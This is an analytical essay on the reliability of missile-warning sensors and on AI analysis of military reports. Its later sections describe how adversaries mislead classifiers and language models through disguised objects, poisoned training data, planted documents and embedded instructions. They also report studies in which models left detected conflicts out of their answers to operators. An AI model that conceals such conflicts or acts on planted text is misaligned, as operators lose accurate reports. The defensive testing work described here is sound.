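The United States has used both satellites and radars to detect missile attacks for decades. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called this combination "a fundamental and critical design feature". In a Soviet attack, they wrote, satellites would probably see all the launches first. Coastal radars would then detect the missiles fired from submarines, and several minutes later the northern radars would detect those launched from Soviet territory. The combination helped expose a false alarm in November 1979, when simulated data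 in NORAD's computers looked like a mass attack. According to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, officers checked the raw satellite data and the radars within minutes, and neither showed any missiles.

Russia also has both, but it has struggled to keep enough satellites working. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, a page on the analyst Pavel Podvig's website, lists radars in operation as of 2026. It estimates that Russia needs four satellites to watch all likely launch areas continuously and probably ten to detect launches reliably. In March 2025 Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2025) counted three. By the end of that year Podvig thought that only one of the six launched was still working, according to NV's *Russia loses most of its missile-warning satellite group* (2025). Three days later he added a post headed "Russian early-warning satellites may not be dead yet",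 listed in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*. The condition of some radars is also uncertain, as Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2026) noted in August.

If a Russian radar reported missiles from an area that no satellite was watching, the officers on duty would have one alarm and no way to get a second. In the example, the second alarm makes the difference between 1% and 99%. Deception would also be easier, because the deceiver would have to fool only the radar. China is generally thought to have both satellites and radars for missile warning, but much less is public about its system.

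#### What the second sensor costs

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a thesis for the US Naval Postgraduate School, estimates how long it takes to wait for the radar. A satellite detects the launch after about two minutes, and its ground station needs another half a minute to evaluate the data. The radar detects the missile three to seven minutes after that, depending on the missile's path. Marsh then allowed half a minute for NORAD's commander to assess the warning and up to six minutes for carrying out an order to retaliate.

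| Time left | Land-based missile (30-minute flight) | Submarine-launched missile (12-minute flight) |
|---|---|---|
| Until impact, after the satellite report | 27.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| Until impact, after the radar confirms it | 20.5 to 24.5 minutes | 2.5 to 6.5 minutes |
| For the president to decide whether to retaliate before impact | 14 to 18 minutes | None |

These are unclassified estimates for the American system of the 1980s, but missiles are no slower today. There is time to confirm an alarm about a missile from another continent, but if the missile comes from a submarine near the coast, confirmation can use up all the time for a decision. In October 1979 a radar falsely indicated a submarine-launched missile off Oregon, and the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, a White House military aide, at four in the morning. *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (National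 Security Archive, 2022) reports that Odom later wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

A state that has to launch its missiles before they are destroyed has a reason to accept weaker evidence of an attack. It can avoid this problem by making sure that enough of its forces would survive an attack for it to wait for confirmation and still retaliate.

### Testing whether two sensors are independent

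Marsh also estimated how often a radar and a satellite would give false alarms close enough together to look like a single attack. With one serious false alarm a year, the chance that another follows within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about one in 19,500. A double false alarm should therefore happen about once in 19,500 years.

The estimate is cautious in one respect, because it counts two false alarms from the same type of sensor as a double alarm. But it assumes that false alarms arrive independently, and Marsh accepted that sabotage would shorten the wait. If some shared cause sets off both alarms once a century, the expected wait falls from 19,500 years to about 100.

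To look for shared causes, a defender can ask, for each pair of sensors, what single event could make both report the same false attack, such as a fault in shared software. Two radars of different designs may run the same tracking program and so misread an unusual input in the same way.

For *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (2025), Shaw, Williams and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, many of whom hoped that more sensors and better data fusion would make warnings more reliable. The report suggests having several distinct AI models vote, so that one model's error cannot cause a false warning. But if all the models use the same falsified data, they may well all give the same wrong answer. They could also share a blind spot from training, because developers have no real data on a large nuclear attack and would have to use artificial data.

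Shared links are easier to trace. In 1980 the satellites and the main coastal radars sent their data directly to all four US command posts. The other sensors, including the northern radars, sent theirs only to NORAD, which passed on the results. The other three posts therefore depended on NORAD's equipment for part of their confirmation of an attack from Soviet territory. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a U.S. Department of Defense memorandum to President Carter, that year's false attack signals came from one faulty component at NORAD, which produced three false warnings in two weeks. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, afterwards told its duty officer that under most conditions he should compare NORAD's data with data received directly from the sensors before alerting crews.

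The American satellites also used the same recorded infrared signatures of Soviet missiles, so a false entry in those records could have misled every satellite at once.

Shared assumptions are the hardest things to find, because people may never have written them down. In the Soviet false alarm of 1983, sunlight reflected off clouds into a satellite's view. A second satellite watching from a similar angle might have detected the same reflection, and anyone who assumed only a rocket could look so bright would have counted two confirmations of a launch.

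Records can also help show whether two sensors' false alarms share a cause. If each sensor gives a false alarm in one hour in 10,000, both should do so in the same hour by chance alone only about once in 11,400 years. A single coincidence in thirty years of records is therefore a strong sign of a shared cause. The absence of coincidences is much weaker evidence against one, because an adversary who has not yet acted may be able to feed false inputs to both sensors, even if their faults are completely independent.

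### How many corrupted sensors a system can tolerate

With two sensors, a defender can see that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With more, the defender can combine the readings so that a few false ones do little harm. Suppose five radars count the objects in an approaching group. Three working radars report 2, 2 and 3, and an adversary makes the other two report 50. The average is 21.4, and the adversary could push it as high as they liked by corrupting just one radar. The median, the middle value when the readings are in order, is 3.

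This works because at least three of the five readings are at or above the median. Only two are corrupted, so at least one sound reading is at or above it. By the same argument, at least one is at or below it, so the median lies within the range of the sound readings. If the adversary corrupts a third radar, the readings become 2, 3, 50, 50 and 50, and the median is 50. For any number of sensors, odd or even, the median is guaranteed to stay within the sound range only while fewer than half are corrupted.

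Taking a median requires sensors that all measure the same thing at the same time, but real systems track moving objects with sensors that measure different things. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) works out the limit on recovering the true state of a system that changes over time according to known linear equations. The adversary may replace the readings of a fixed set of sensors with any values, and the defender must work from a series of readings without knowing which sensors these are.

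Their main condition concerns pairs of possible states, such as "missile" and "no missile". The defender can always recover the true state despite *q* corrupted sensors if, and only if, for every pair, more than 2*q* sensors would each give different readings for the two states at some point in the series.

Suppose that only four sensors can distinguish a missile from no missile, and that the adversary can corrupt two of them. If there is no missile, the adversary makes two of the sensors show one. If there is a missile, the adversary makes the other two show none. The defender gets the same readings in both cases, with two sensors indicating a missile and two indicating none, so no calculation can tell the cases apart.

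A system can therefore never tolerate the corruption of half its sensors or more. Fawzi and colleagues also proved that almost all linear systems can tolerate the maximum number below that limit, such as two corrupted sensors out of five or four out of ten. Taking more readings helps only up to a point that depends on the number of variables in the system.

"Almost all" is used here in a technical sense that covers systems whose equations have no special structure. Warning systems usually have a lot of structure, so the result may not apply to them. If a country has twenty radars but only two cover a particular approach, an aircraft there affects the readings of only those two. The system cannot tolerate even one corrupted radar on that approach, however many sound ones it has elsewhere. Defenders should count the sensors that would respond to each threat, not the total.

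Calculating the exact limit for a given system is also hard. The obvious method may have to check every subset of the sensors, or about a billion subsets for 30 sensors, and a much faster general method is unlikely to exist.

The result also depends on the adversary corrupting the same sensors throughout. Fawzi and colleagues consider this realistic because taking over a sensor is slow compared with the calculation. This condition is less realistic for spoofing, because a deceiver can transmit to one radar and then another without taking over either. A good decoy is a worse problem, because it misleads every sensor that cannot tell it from the real thing.

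### False readings that agree with one another

Engineers often look for bad data by checking whether the readings are consistent. In a simple case, one meter shows 100 megawatts flowing into a junction of a power grid, and two others show 60 and 40 flowing out. If someone changes the 60 to 80, the outflow no longer matches the inflow, and operators can tell that something is wrong. But if someone also changes the 100 to 120, the figures balance again, even though two of the three readings are false.

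*False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2011) showed that this weakness extends to whole grids. A control centre calculates the state of the grid that best fits all its meter readings, then measures how far the readings depart from that state. It treats a large mismatch as a sign of bad data. But an adversary who knows how the grid is connected can choose false readings that all fit some other possible state, so the mismatch stays as small as it was before.

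The researchers simulated such attacks on standard test grids. In the largest, which had 300 junctions, an adversary who wanted to falsify one chosen variable usually had to control only ten of the 1,122 meters. So few are enough because a change at any one point of the grid affects only a handful of meters. If the adversary controls all of those, no correct reading is left to contradict the false ones.

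The attack is harder in practice. The attacker must know the grid's current layout, which changes often and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres, and many of the meters are in guarded places. The study also used a simplified model of power flow that becomes less accurate for large grids. Liu and colleagues accept that experienced operators might notice something odd.

A defender can give some of the meters extra protection, for example by authenticating their data at the source. If these meters alone are enough to determine the state of the whole grid, any false estimate of that state will conflict with at least one of their readings.

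In June 1980, officers rejected a false warning of a missile attack partly because displays at different command posts showed different numbers of missiles, in no sensible pattern. That inconsistency was good evidence against the alarm, but someone faking an attack would try to make the numbers match and the missiles follow plausible paths. Inconsistent data should therefore lower belief in an alarm more than consistent data should raise it.

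### Historical false-alarm counts

The best official figures on American false alarms come from the conference calls in which officers assessed possible attacks. The first step was the missile display conference between the command posts. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a "threat assessment conference" added more senior people. The last step, a "missile attack conference", would have included the president, and by 1985 nobody had ever called one. Marsh obtained the yearly numbers from NORAD:

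| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, officers met 999 times to assess a possible threat, or about once every two and a half days. The six threat assessment conferences averaged one about every 10,200 hours, close to the false-alarm rate in the example.

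Neither figure counts only false alarms, since many of the conferences concerned real missiles. A 1980 Defense Department background paper, released through the National Security Archive, mentions 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year, most of which officers quickly dismissed because the missiles were heading somewhere harmless. A declassified memorandum in the same archive describes a display conference held after an operator's mistake caused test data to go out as real. Marsh treats all six threat assessment conferences as false alarms in which the sensor sites saw nothing, but Hart and Goldwater's descriptions of the four in 1979 and 1980 contradict this. One began when a radar detected a real rocket body falling out of orbit, and another when the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise.

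The trends are also hard to interpret. Possible threats rose sixfold, but Marsh attributes the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet testing and new rules about when to hold a conference. Threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980, perhaps partly because NORAD had become more willing to end the process when a sensor site reported nothing. Some false alarms are missing because NORAD kept no record of false data from computer and communications faults before June 1980. Its spokesmen could only say that these might happen two or three times a year.

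Such counts cannot give the rate of deliberate deception, because they record how officers resolved an event, which may be little evidence of who caused it. If someone had tested the system with a false signal and the officers had attributed it to solar reflection, it would be counted among the routine conferences.

Even if investigators had explained every event in those seven years and found no deception, the record would settle little. If deception were equally likely in every hour, statisticians could be 95% confident only that its rate was below about one in 20,000 an hour. A rate of one in 100,000 was enough to reduce belief in two alarms to 9%, and ruling that rate out with the same confidence would take 34 years of such records.

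Defenders therefore have to estimate the fabrication rate from what they know about who could reach both sensors and what those people would gain, and should use a range instead of a single figure. The range may be very wide. With the sensors in the example and a one-in-a-million chance of an attack, the chance that two alarms mean an attack is 90% if the fabrication rate is one in 10 million an hour, and 1% if it is one in 10,000.

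## Checking how AI analysis handles false reports

Armed forces now leave some of this weighing of evidence to AI. A classifier assigns sensor data, such as a radar track or an infrared image, to a category such as "drone" or "bird". A language model, software trained on huge amounts of text, can read reports from many sources, combine them into an account of what is happening and recommend what to do.

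Kane and Chaudhry report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026) that US Central Command used the language model Claude in Operation Epic Fury, its 2026 campaign against Iran. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), Richard, Frase and colleagues cite Agent Network as an example of a system whose makers promise rigorous testing although the methods for it are not yet fully worked out.

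### How false data mislead each kind of AI

A classifier learns the boundaries between categories from labelled examples. An adversary can alter an object so that its measurements fall on the wrong side of a boundary, even if the change wouldn't fool a person. *Consensus Within, Competition Between* (Ullah, Acharya and Khojasteh, 2026) mentions a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier consistently labelled as a rifle. Someone looking at the same picture would have caught the mistake, so a human check is most useful when the person sees the original data and not just the label.

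Corrupted training data change where a classifier draws the line between harmless and threatening objects. An intruder could mislabel examples in a database, but an adversary may not need access to one. If it sends unarmed drones of one type for months, a classifier trained on the wreckage will learn that the type is harmless. Armed drones of the same type can then be classified as harmless, whether or not the adversary planned this.

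A language model is easier to reach because it reads text, which almost anyone can publish. A planted document may make a false claim or contain words that the model treats as an instruction. False documents can also enter its training data or the library it searches for answers. Authentication helps detect forged reports, but not false reports from a genuine source that somebody has fooled. Language models also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them. For example, a chatbot reportedly misidentified a ship's cargo.

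Testers can check a classifier on known objects by counting its misses and false alarms. A language model's summary is harder to score because it may be partly right and its fluent prose can hide that a conclusion rests on a single report.

### WARBENCH

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) is one of the few public tests of how language models handle conflicting military reports. It uses 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The researchers cut long wars down to single engagements, removed the names of countries and places, and discarded scenarios that the models seemed to have memorised. The model reads a description of the terrain, forces and supplies, then drafts a plan as the commander. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-storey building beside a crowded maternity hospital, and a government commander who is almost out of ammunition has to reopen the supply road.

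The researchers tested nine models. Three were leading commercial ones (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro), three were large open models, and three were small enough to run on a laptop. A plan could earn up to three points for its choice of targets, three for its use of forces, two for timing and two for protecting the commander's own troops. Three language models marked each plan against a fixed rubric, and the researchers averaged the marks and converted them to a scale from 0 to 1.

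To test how models handle contradictory intelligence, the researchers replaced 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the tactical facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources. In a separate test, they deleted the same shares of the text. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, scored 0.84 with full information. Its score fell to 0.74 when 40% of the information was deleted, but to 0.48 when 40% was contradicted. Deletion had to reach 60% to lower the score about as far, to 0.52. The small model Llama-3.2-3B fell from 0.17 to 0.06 when 40% of its information was contradictory.

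According to Li and colleagues, the models tended to pick one thread of intelligence arbitrarily and ignore reports that contradicted it. When information was missing, they often relied on whatever simple figures remained, such as troop numbers, instead of requesting more information.

A model can also contradict itself even when all its information is accurate. In the hospital scenario, DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed tricking the rebels with a false radio warning of a helicopter attack, although it had just noted that a dust storm had grounded the helicopters.

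#### What the test leaves out

The scores measure the quality of a battle plan. The rubric gives no points for noticing that reports conflict, or for delaying a decision until someone has checked. A model that answered "these reports disagree, so send a patrol first" might even lose points for timing. The researchers concluded from reading the answers that models ignored contradictions, but they don't say how often this happened.

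No human officers took the test. If a false report replaced the only true one, nobody could have recovered the truth, so part of the fall from 0.84 to 0.48 may reflect lost information rather than poor reasoning.

The marking is another weakness. The three judges were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were also among the models tested. Li and colleagues compared the judges with human experts on 27 scenarios, but they report accuracy for spotting violations of the laws of war, not for marking tactics.

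The test may also understate what a deceiver could do. The researchers randomly chose which facts to contradict, while an adversary would choose the most important ones and try to make the false reports agree with one another. The scenarios are also about how to fight a battle that has already begun, so they don't measure how often a model would miss an attack or raise a false alarm when judging whether one is happening.

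WARBENCH is therefore good evidence that contradictory reports harmed the plans of early-2026 models more than missing reports did, but weak evidence of how much harm contradictory reports would do in a warning system.

### Results on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of WARBENCH on newer models, but two studies from late 2026 cover parts of the same question.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether models tell the user when a document contradicts the answer they would give without it. They gave five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, questions on health, psychology and economics that all five could answer, along with a convincing document that supported a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice test, the models gave the document's answer more than half the time on most sets of questions, and only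 about a third of responses mentioned the conflict. Responses that mentioned it were much more likely to keep the right answer.

Gemini and two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer, so an operator who sees only the answer would not learn of it. In more realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible. Overall, they were no more likely to flag a conflict when the stakes were high.

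These models had already learned the right answer in training. A model in a real warning centre could do worse, because its training can't include whether a missile is in the air at that moment, and it can only compare reports with one another. On the other hand, an operator could easily give a model general instructions to look for conflicts, which Luo and colleagues did not do.

Ullah and colleagues tested a simpler kind of deception in a simulated battle, in which four defenders tried to keep two or four intruders out of a protected area. In one version, a language model commanded all the defenders, one of which was compromised and reported false positions for an intruder. When the commander was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a cheap model, intruders got through in 15 of 60 games with no defender compromised and in 22 of 60 with the false reports. When it was GPT-6.1 Sol, a much stronger model,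 they got through in 8 games without the false reports and 4 with them.

The false reports therefore did not visibly harm GPT-6.1 Sol's performance, and the fall from 8 to 4 is small enough to be due to chance. This result is much better than WARBENCH's, but the task was also easier. Only one defender in four sent false reports, and the others had their own sensors. The simulation had no sensor noise, and it paused while the models generated their answers. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds to answer, a delay that would matter against a real drone.

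### Making a model less ready to escalate

Other researchers have studied whether language models recommend force too readily. In an earlier war game, five models playing countries all tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear weapons. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of that experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried simple ways to reduce escalation.

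The model played eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. Without any remedy, the average score over ten games was 6.37. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| A 50-word summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
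| Asking the model to write down how it would balance its aims against the risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Lowering the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are, from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Asking the model to write down ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The study did not give any country a fabricated report or test whether the model could recognise one. The games also began in a neutral situation, and the score did not account for whether a country achieved its aims, so the results can't show whether the calmer model would have responded properly to a real attack.

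A prompt that discourages escalation probably works like a higher detection threshold, so the model may also underreact to real reports more often. Lowering the temperature makes the model's answers more repeatable, and therefore easier for an adversary to learn by probing.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight larger models on 76 escalation scenarios, varying the wording and the country the model advised. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. This study didn't vary whether reports were true either, but it found an inconsistency that would complicate such a test. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. On 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and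 a non-nuclear one in others.

If a tester adds a false report and the recommendation changes, the change may be due to chance, so the tester has to run the scenario many times with the false report and many times without it. If the report raises the rate of a dangerous recommendation from 10% to 30%, the tester needs about 60 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

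### Whether AI favours detection or deception

Many of the experts Shaw and colleagues interviewed hoped AI would make warnings more reliable by combining more data. Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in the book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI also strengthens deception, so more sensors and faster analysis won't necessarily give a clearer picture.

The simulation by Ullah and colleagues offers some of the best evidence for both views. In a second experiment, they added birds and civilian drones to the battle and gave the models a picture of every object. A false alarm could send a defender into a bird or a civilian drone, and any defender that hit one was lost. Teams using the cheap model lost 12 defenders this way, while teams using GPT-6.1 Sol lost none. In one team, GPT-6.1 Sol dismissed the birds every time and the civilian drones 91% of the time,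 but the real intruders only 1% of the time. The better model gave far fewer false alarms and missed hardly any intruders when nobody was trying to deceive it.

The researchers then replaced the intruders' pictures with photographs of drones built from stuffed birds. They tested GPT-6.1 Sol as a single commander and as a team in which each defender had its own copy of the model and bid for tasks.

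| Intruders destroyed, out of 20 | Ordinary pictures | Disguised as birds | Disguised, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single commander | 14 | 2 | 14 |
| Defenders bidding for tasks | 20 | 4 | 14 |

The disguise was poor. Two of the four photographs showed a person holding the drone, and another showed it on an office desk. The models also received each object's speed, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird in the simulation. GPT-6.1 Sol had the evidence to detect the disguise but usually relied on the photograph.

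Adding the sentence "Some red intruders may be disguised as birds" undid most of the damage for GPT-6.1 Sol but much less of it for the cheap model. This is encouraging, but it shows only that the stronger model can resist a trick that someone has described to it, and an adversary will try one that nobody has anticipated. The exact numbers are also uncertain because each team played only five games.

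AI also makes written evidence easier to fake. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models write and repeatedly refine false evidence for 4,800 false news claims. GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest claims was 1.94 without the evidence and 3.91 with it, on a scale from 1 (strongly disbelieve) to 5 (strongly believe). In 29% of cases across the study, a model shifted from cautious advice, such as waiting for confirmation, to riskier advice. People might have done no better, since human experts judged 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. The researchers produced the evidence with GPT-4.1, which was already an old model.

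Defenders can also deceive an attacker's AI. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how defenders planted false information in computer networks to mislead ARTEX, an AI agent that tries to break in. In 30 of 110 runs, ARTEX reported planted information as real. In five runs, it correctly called one item a decoy or trap but still reported a planted item as real.

In the earlier example, fabrications set off both sensors about ten times as often as real attacks did. AI would have to catch about 90% of these fabrications, without rejecting any real attack, for an alarm from both sensors to mean even a 50% chance of attack. If AI also made fabrications ten times as common, it would have to catch about 99%.

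On present evidence, AI is likely to reduce accidental false alarms, perhaps greatly. There is much less reason to expect it to reduce fabricated ones, because models that perform well on honest data can fail badly when someone changes the data on purpose. All of this evidence comes from laboratories and simulations, not from national warning systems. In practice, the outcome may depend less on the model than on whether the defender has a source of evidence that the deceiver can't manipulate.

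#### Data as a military target

*The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) argues that when AI analyzes large amounts of data, corrupting that data becomes a military strategy. The paper notes that the United States, Russia, China and Israel are adopting AI to support military decisions, and that Iran has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target American bases.

They also warn of consequences for civilians who use data. This seems right, because military analysts and civilians often rely on the same sources, such as ship positions, flight tracking, maps and news. If an enemy is using public data to find a state's bases, that state has a reason to falsify the data, which would also mislead everyone else who uses them. In 2021, for example, false tracks of two NATO warships near Sevastopol appeared in a system meant to prevent collisions.

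A large collection of public data is less reassuring to a defender than its size suggests. Adding a thousand sources that anyone can edit may give an adversary more places to plant false reports without making the evidence any more independent.

### What a buyer can demand

A supplier's overall accuracy figure is of little use here because it usually describes performance on data that nobody has falsified. A buyer can instead ask for four specific things.

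#### Source tracking

Every statement in an AI summary should link to the reports it rests on, and each report to its origin. The number of separate origins is what matters, because two reports that repeat the same message are not independent confirmation. Software that counts documents instead will overestimate the support for a false story whenever it spreads.

The buyer should also test whether the links between reports and conclusions are accurate. If the system shows that a conclusion depends on a report, removing that report should change the conclusion, and removing an unrelated one should not. Buyers may find few finished products. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on AI for gathering intelligence from public sources, found no paper that proposed a complete system for checking claims across sources, tracking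 their origin and detecting hostile content.

#### Explicit reporting of conflict

The system should tell the operator when reports disagree, name the reports on each side and explain which it relied on. Testers can insert known contradictions and count how many the system mentions in its answer, since operators can't see those mentioned only in its hidden reasoning. They should include subtle contradictions, because Luo and colleagues found that models missed those most. They should also include scenarios with no contradictions, so that a system that flags everything doesn't get a perfect score.

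Wan and colleagues had some success with a separate model that examines what a piece of evidence may be intended to make the reader believe or do, and warns the main model before it reads the evidence. Such a check also needs testing on genuine reports, because real evidence of an attack pushes the reader towards a drastic response too. Flagging evidence for that reason would cause some real attacks to be missed.

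#### The option to withhold judgement

A system that must always choose between "attack" and "no attack" will guess when the evidence is poor. It also needs to be able to answer that the evidence is inconclusive and state what further evidence would settle the question. *EviBench* (2026), a test based on product listings, suggests how to score this. It measures how often a model declines to answer when it should, and separately how often it declines although the evidence is sufficient. In one example, a size chart gives a measurement as 52 cm and the product details give it as 55 cm, so the model should report the conflict and give no figure.

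Both rates matter in a warning system. An adversary planning a real attack could plant contradictions to make the system withhold judgement for as long as possible. The buyer should therefore find out how much false data it takes to cause this, and make sure that someone then checks another source instead of waiting.

#### Tests against an adversary who adapts

A fixed set of tricks soon becomes a poor test because developers can train the system to recognise them. If a system resists all 59 different deceptions drawn from a pool, a tester can be 95% confident that it would fail against fewer than 5% of the deceptions in that pool, but a real adversary will look for deceptions outside it.

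The buyer should instead hire a team that can see what a real adversary could see, change its approach after each attempt and keep its methods from the developers until the test is over. The number of attempts and the amount of access the team needed to succeed are useful results. The team should try altered inputs, corrupted training data and planted documents. It should also test the complete system with its operators, because a weakness may lie in how the parts interact.

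Such results also go out of date. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that AI agents undermine all eight assumptions behind them. An agent may choose new sources or carry memories from one task to the next, so it can behave differently after passing a test even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues recommend making narrow claims about what a system can do and specifying the conditions under which the evidence expires. A contract could require a new test after any change of model, data source or instructions, and after a fixed period even if nothing seems to have changed.

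## Deciding what may happen without human approval

Someone has to decide in advance which actions may follow an alarm without further human approval. An automated response can stop an attack that would be over before anyone had read the alert, but it also lets anyone who can fake the alarm trigger the response.

### A rule for delegating a response

For each possible action, the defender needs to estimate three quantities:

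- *p*, the chance that the alarm is real
- *F*, the harm of acting on a fabricated alarm, after undoing whatever the defender can undo
- *W*, the extra harm that a real attack would do while a person checks the alarm

An automated response does less harm on average than waiting if *p* × *W* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*. In the earlier example, allowing for fabrication, the chance of attack after two alarms was only 9%, or about ten false double alarms for every real one. An automated response would then make sense only if waiting during a real attack did more than ten times as much harm as a mistaken response. After a single alarm, with a 1% chance of attack, waiting would have to do about a hundred times as much harm.

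*W* should include only the damage that the delay adds. It is easy to overestimate it by counting all the damage an attack would do. If a missile is ten minutes away, a 30-second check may add no damage. But if a missile flying at 300 metres a second appears over a ship's horizon 30 kilometres away, it will hit in 100 seconds, and the same check uses up almost a third of the time available to shoot it down.

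Automating a response also changes *p*, because an adversary has more reason to fabricate an alarm if it knows what will follow. The defender should therefore estimate *p* as if the adversary already knew about the automation. If plausible estimates lead to different answers about whether to automate, a person should decide whether to respond.

| Action | Harm if the alarm is fabricated | Harm of waiting for a check | Can the defender undo it? | What to automate |
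|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on a radar | Reveals the radar's position and signal | Late detection of a real attack | Only partly, since the adversary keeps its recording | Only radars that the adversary has already located or that can move |
| Intercepting a missile over one's own territory | Debris, a wasted interceptor, or a hit on a friendly aircraft | A hit on whatever the missile was aimed at | No | Only fast attacks in airspace closed to crewed aircraft |
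| Cyber retaliation | Damage to an innocent party | Usually little, if the defender can block the attack | Rarely | Blocking, but no counterattack |
| Nuclear launch | Nuclear war | Loss of some of the means to retaliate | No | Nothing |

Interception is the hardest of these to judge. An interceptor fired at a false echo is wasted and may fall on someone's house. Shooting down a real aircraft mistaken for a missile is worse. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes two accidents in 2003 in which the American Patriot system killed three people in friendly aircraft. The system's automated tracking and identification failed, and its crews' established practice was to leave it on the automated settings.

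A commander can limit this danger by allowing automatic fire only in a closed area and for a short time. Whoever switches it on for an hour has in effect approved every shot in that hour, so they need to know what else might fly through the area.

No realistic estimate favours automating nuclear launch. If a mistaken launch would do 1,000 times as much harm as waiting during a real attack, the chance that the attack is real would have to exceed 99.9% to justify launching. In the earlier example, two independent alarms raised that chance to only 99%, even without deception.

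The Soviet Union nevertheless automated part of the process during the Cold War. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that the Soviet "Dead Hand" system, once switched on, used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had no working link to the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a lower-level officer in a bunker. A nuclear explosion is much harder to fake than a radar track, and a person would still have made the final decision, but that officer would have known very little about what had happened.

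### The false Associated Press tweet

On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones fell around 1% and the companies in the S&P 500 lost about $136 billion in value. The agency and the White House quickly said that the report was false, and share prices recovered within minutes. The Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility.

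Some trading firms used software that traded on the news, which probably accounts for part of the selling. Other programs respond only to prices and may sell or stop buying when prices fall, so the tweet could have affected them indirectly, through other traders' selling. People sold too, and it is uncertain how much they and each kind of program contributed.

Military systems could set one another off in the same way. If a false echo makes one country switch on its radars, a neighbour's software may treat the signals as preparation for an attack. A defender should therefore consider how its automated responses will look to other automated systems. It can also limit how many of these responses may occur before a person must review the situation.

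US stock exchanges have a limit of this kind, which pauses all trading if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. The fall in 2013 was much too small to trigger it. A loose limit was tolerable because the market as a whole could recover, although anyone whose program sold at the bottom lost money permanently.

### Snowden's account of MonsterMind

Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA), described a more dangerous kind of automation in an interview with James Bamford for *Wired* in August 2014. He said the agency was developing a programme called MonsterMind, which would recognise the start of a foreign cyberattack from patterns in internet traffic, block it, and be able to strike back with no human involved.

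Snowden objected that attackers can disguise where an attack comes from. He said that someone in China could make an attack appear to come from Russia, and that the United States might then hit a Russian hospital. The NSA did not confirm his account of the programme, and the interview describes no case of the programme striking anyone.

The objection is sound whether or not the programme worked as he described. Blocking suspicious traffic is a good candidate for automation because delay can be damaging and an operator can reverse a mistake quickly. Once the defender has blocked the attack, waiting a day before striking back does little harm, and investigators can use the time to find out who was responsible. If blocking fails, striking back may seem more urgent, but the chance of hitting an innocent party is just as high, because the computers sending the traffic may belong to people who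 don't know that an attacker is using them.

### Whether a person catches the error

The usual answer to all these dangers is to keep a "human in the loop", a person who must approve the action. The best-known example in its favour is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983, when Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov declined to pass on the satellite report of five American missiles. Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that Petrov doubted the report because he thought the United States was unlikely to attack with only five missiles and knew that the system was new and relatively untested. Petrov's superiors later reprimanded him for breaking protocol.

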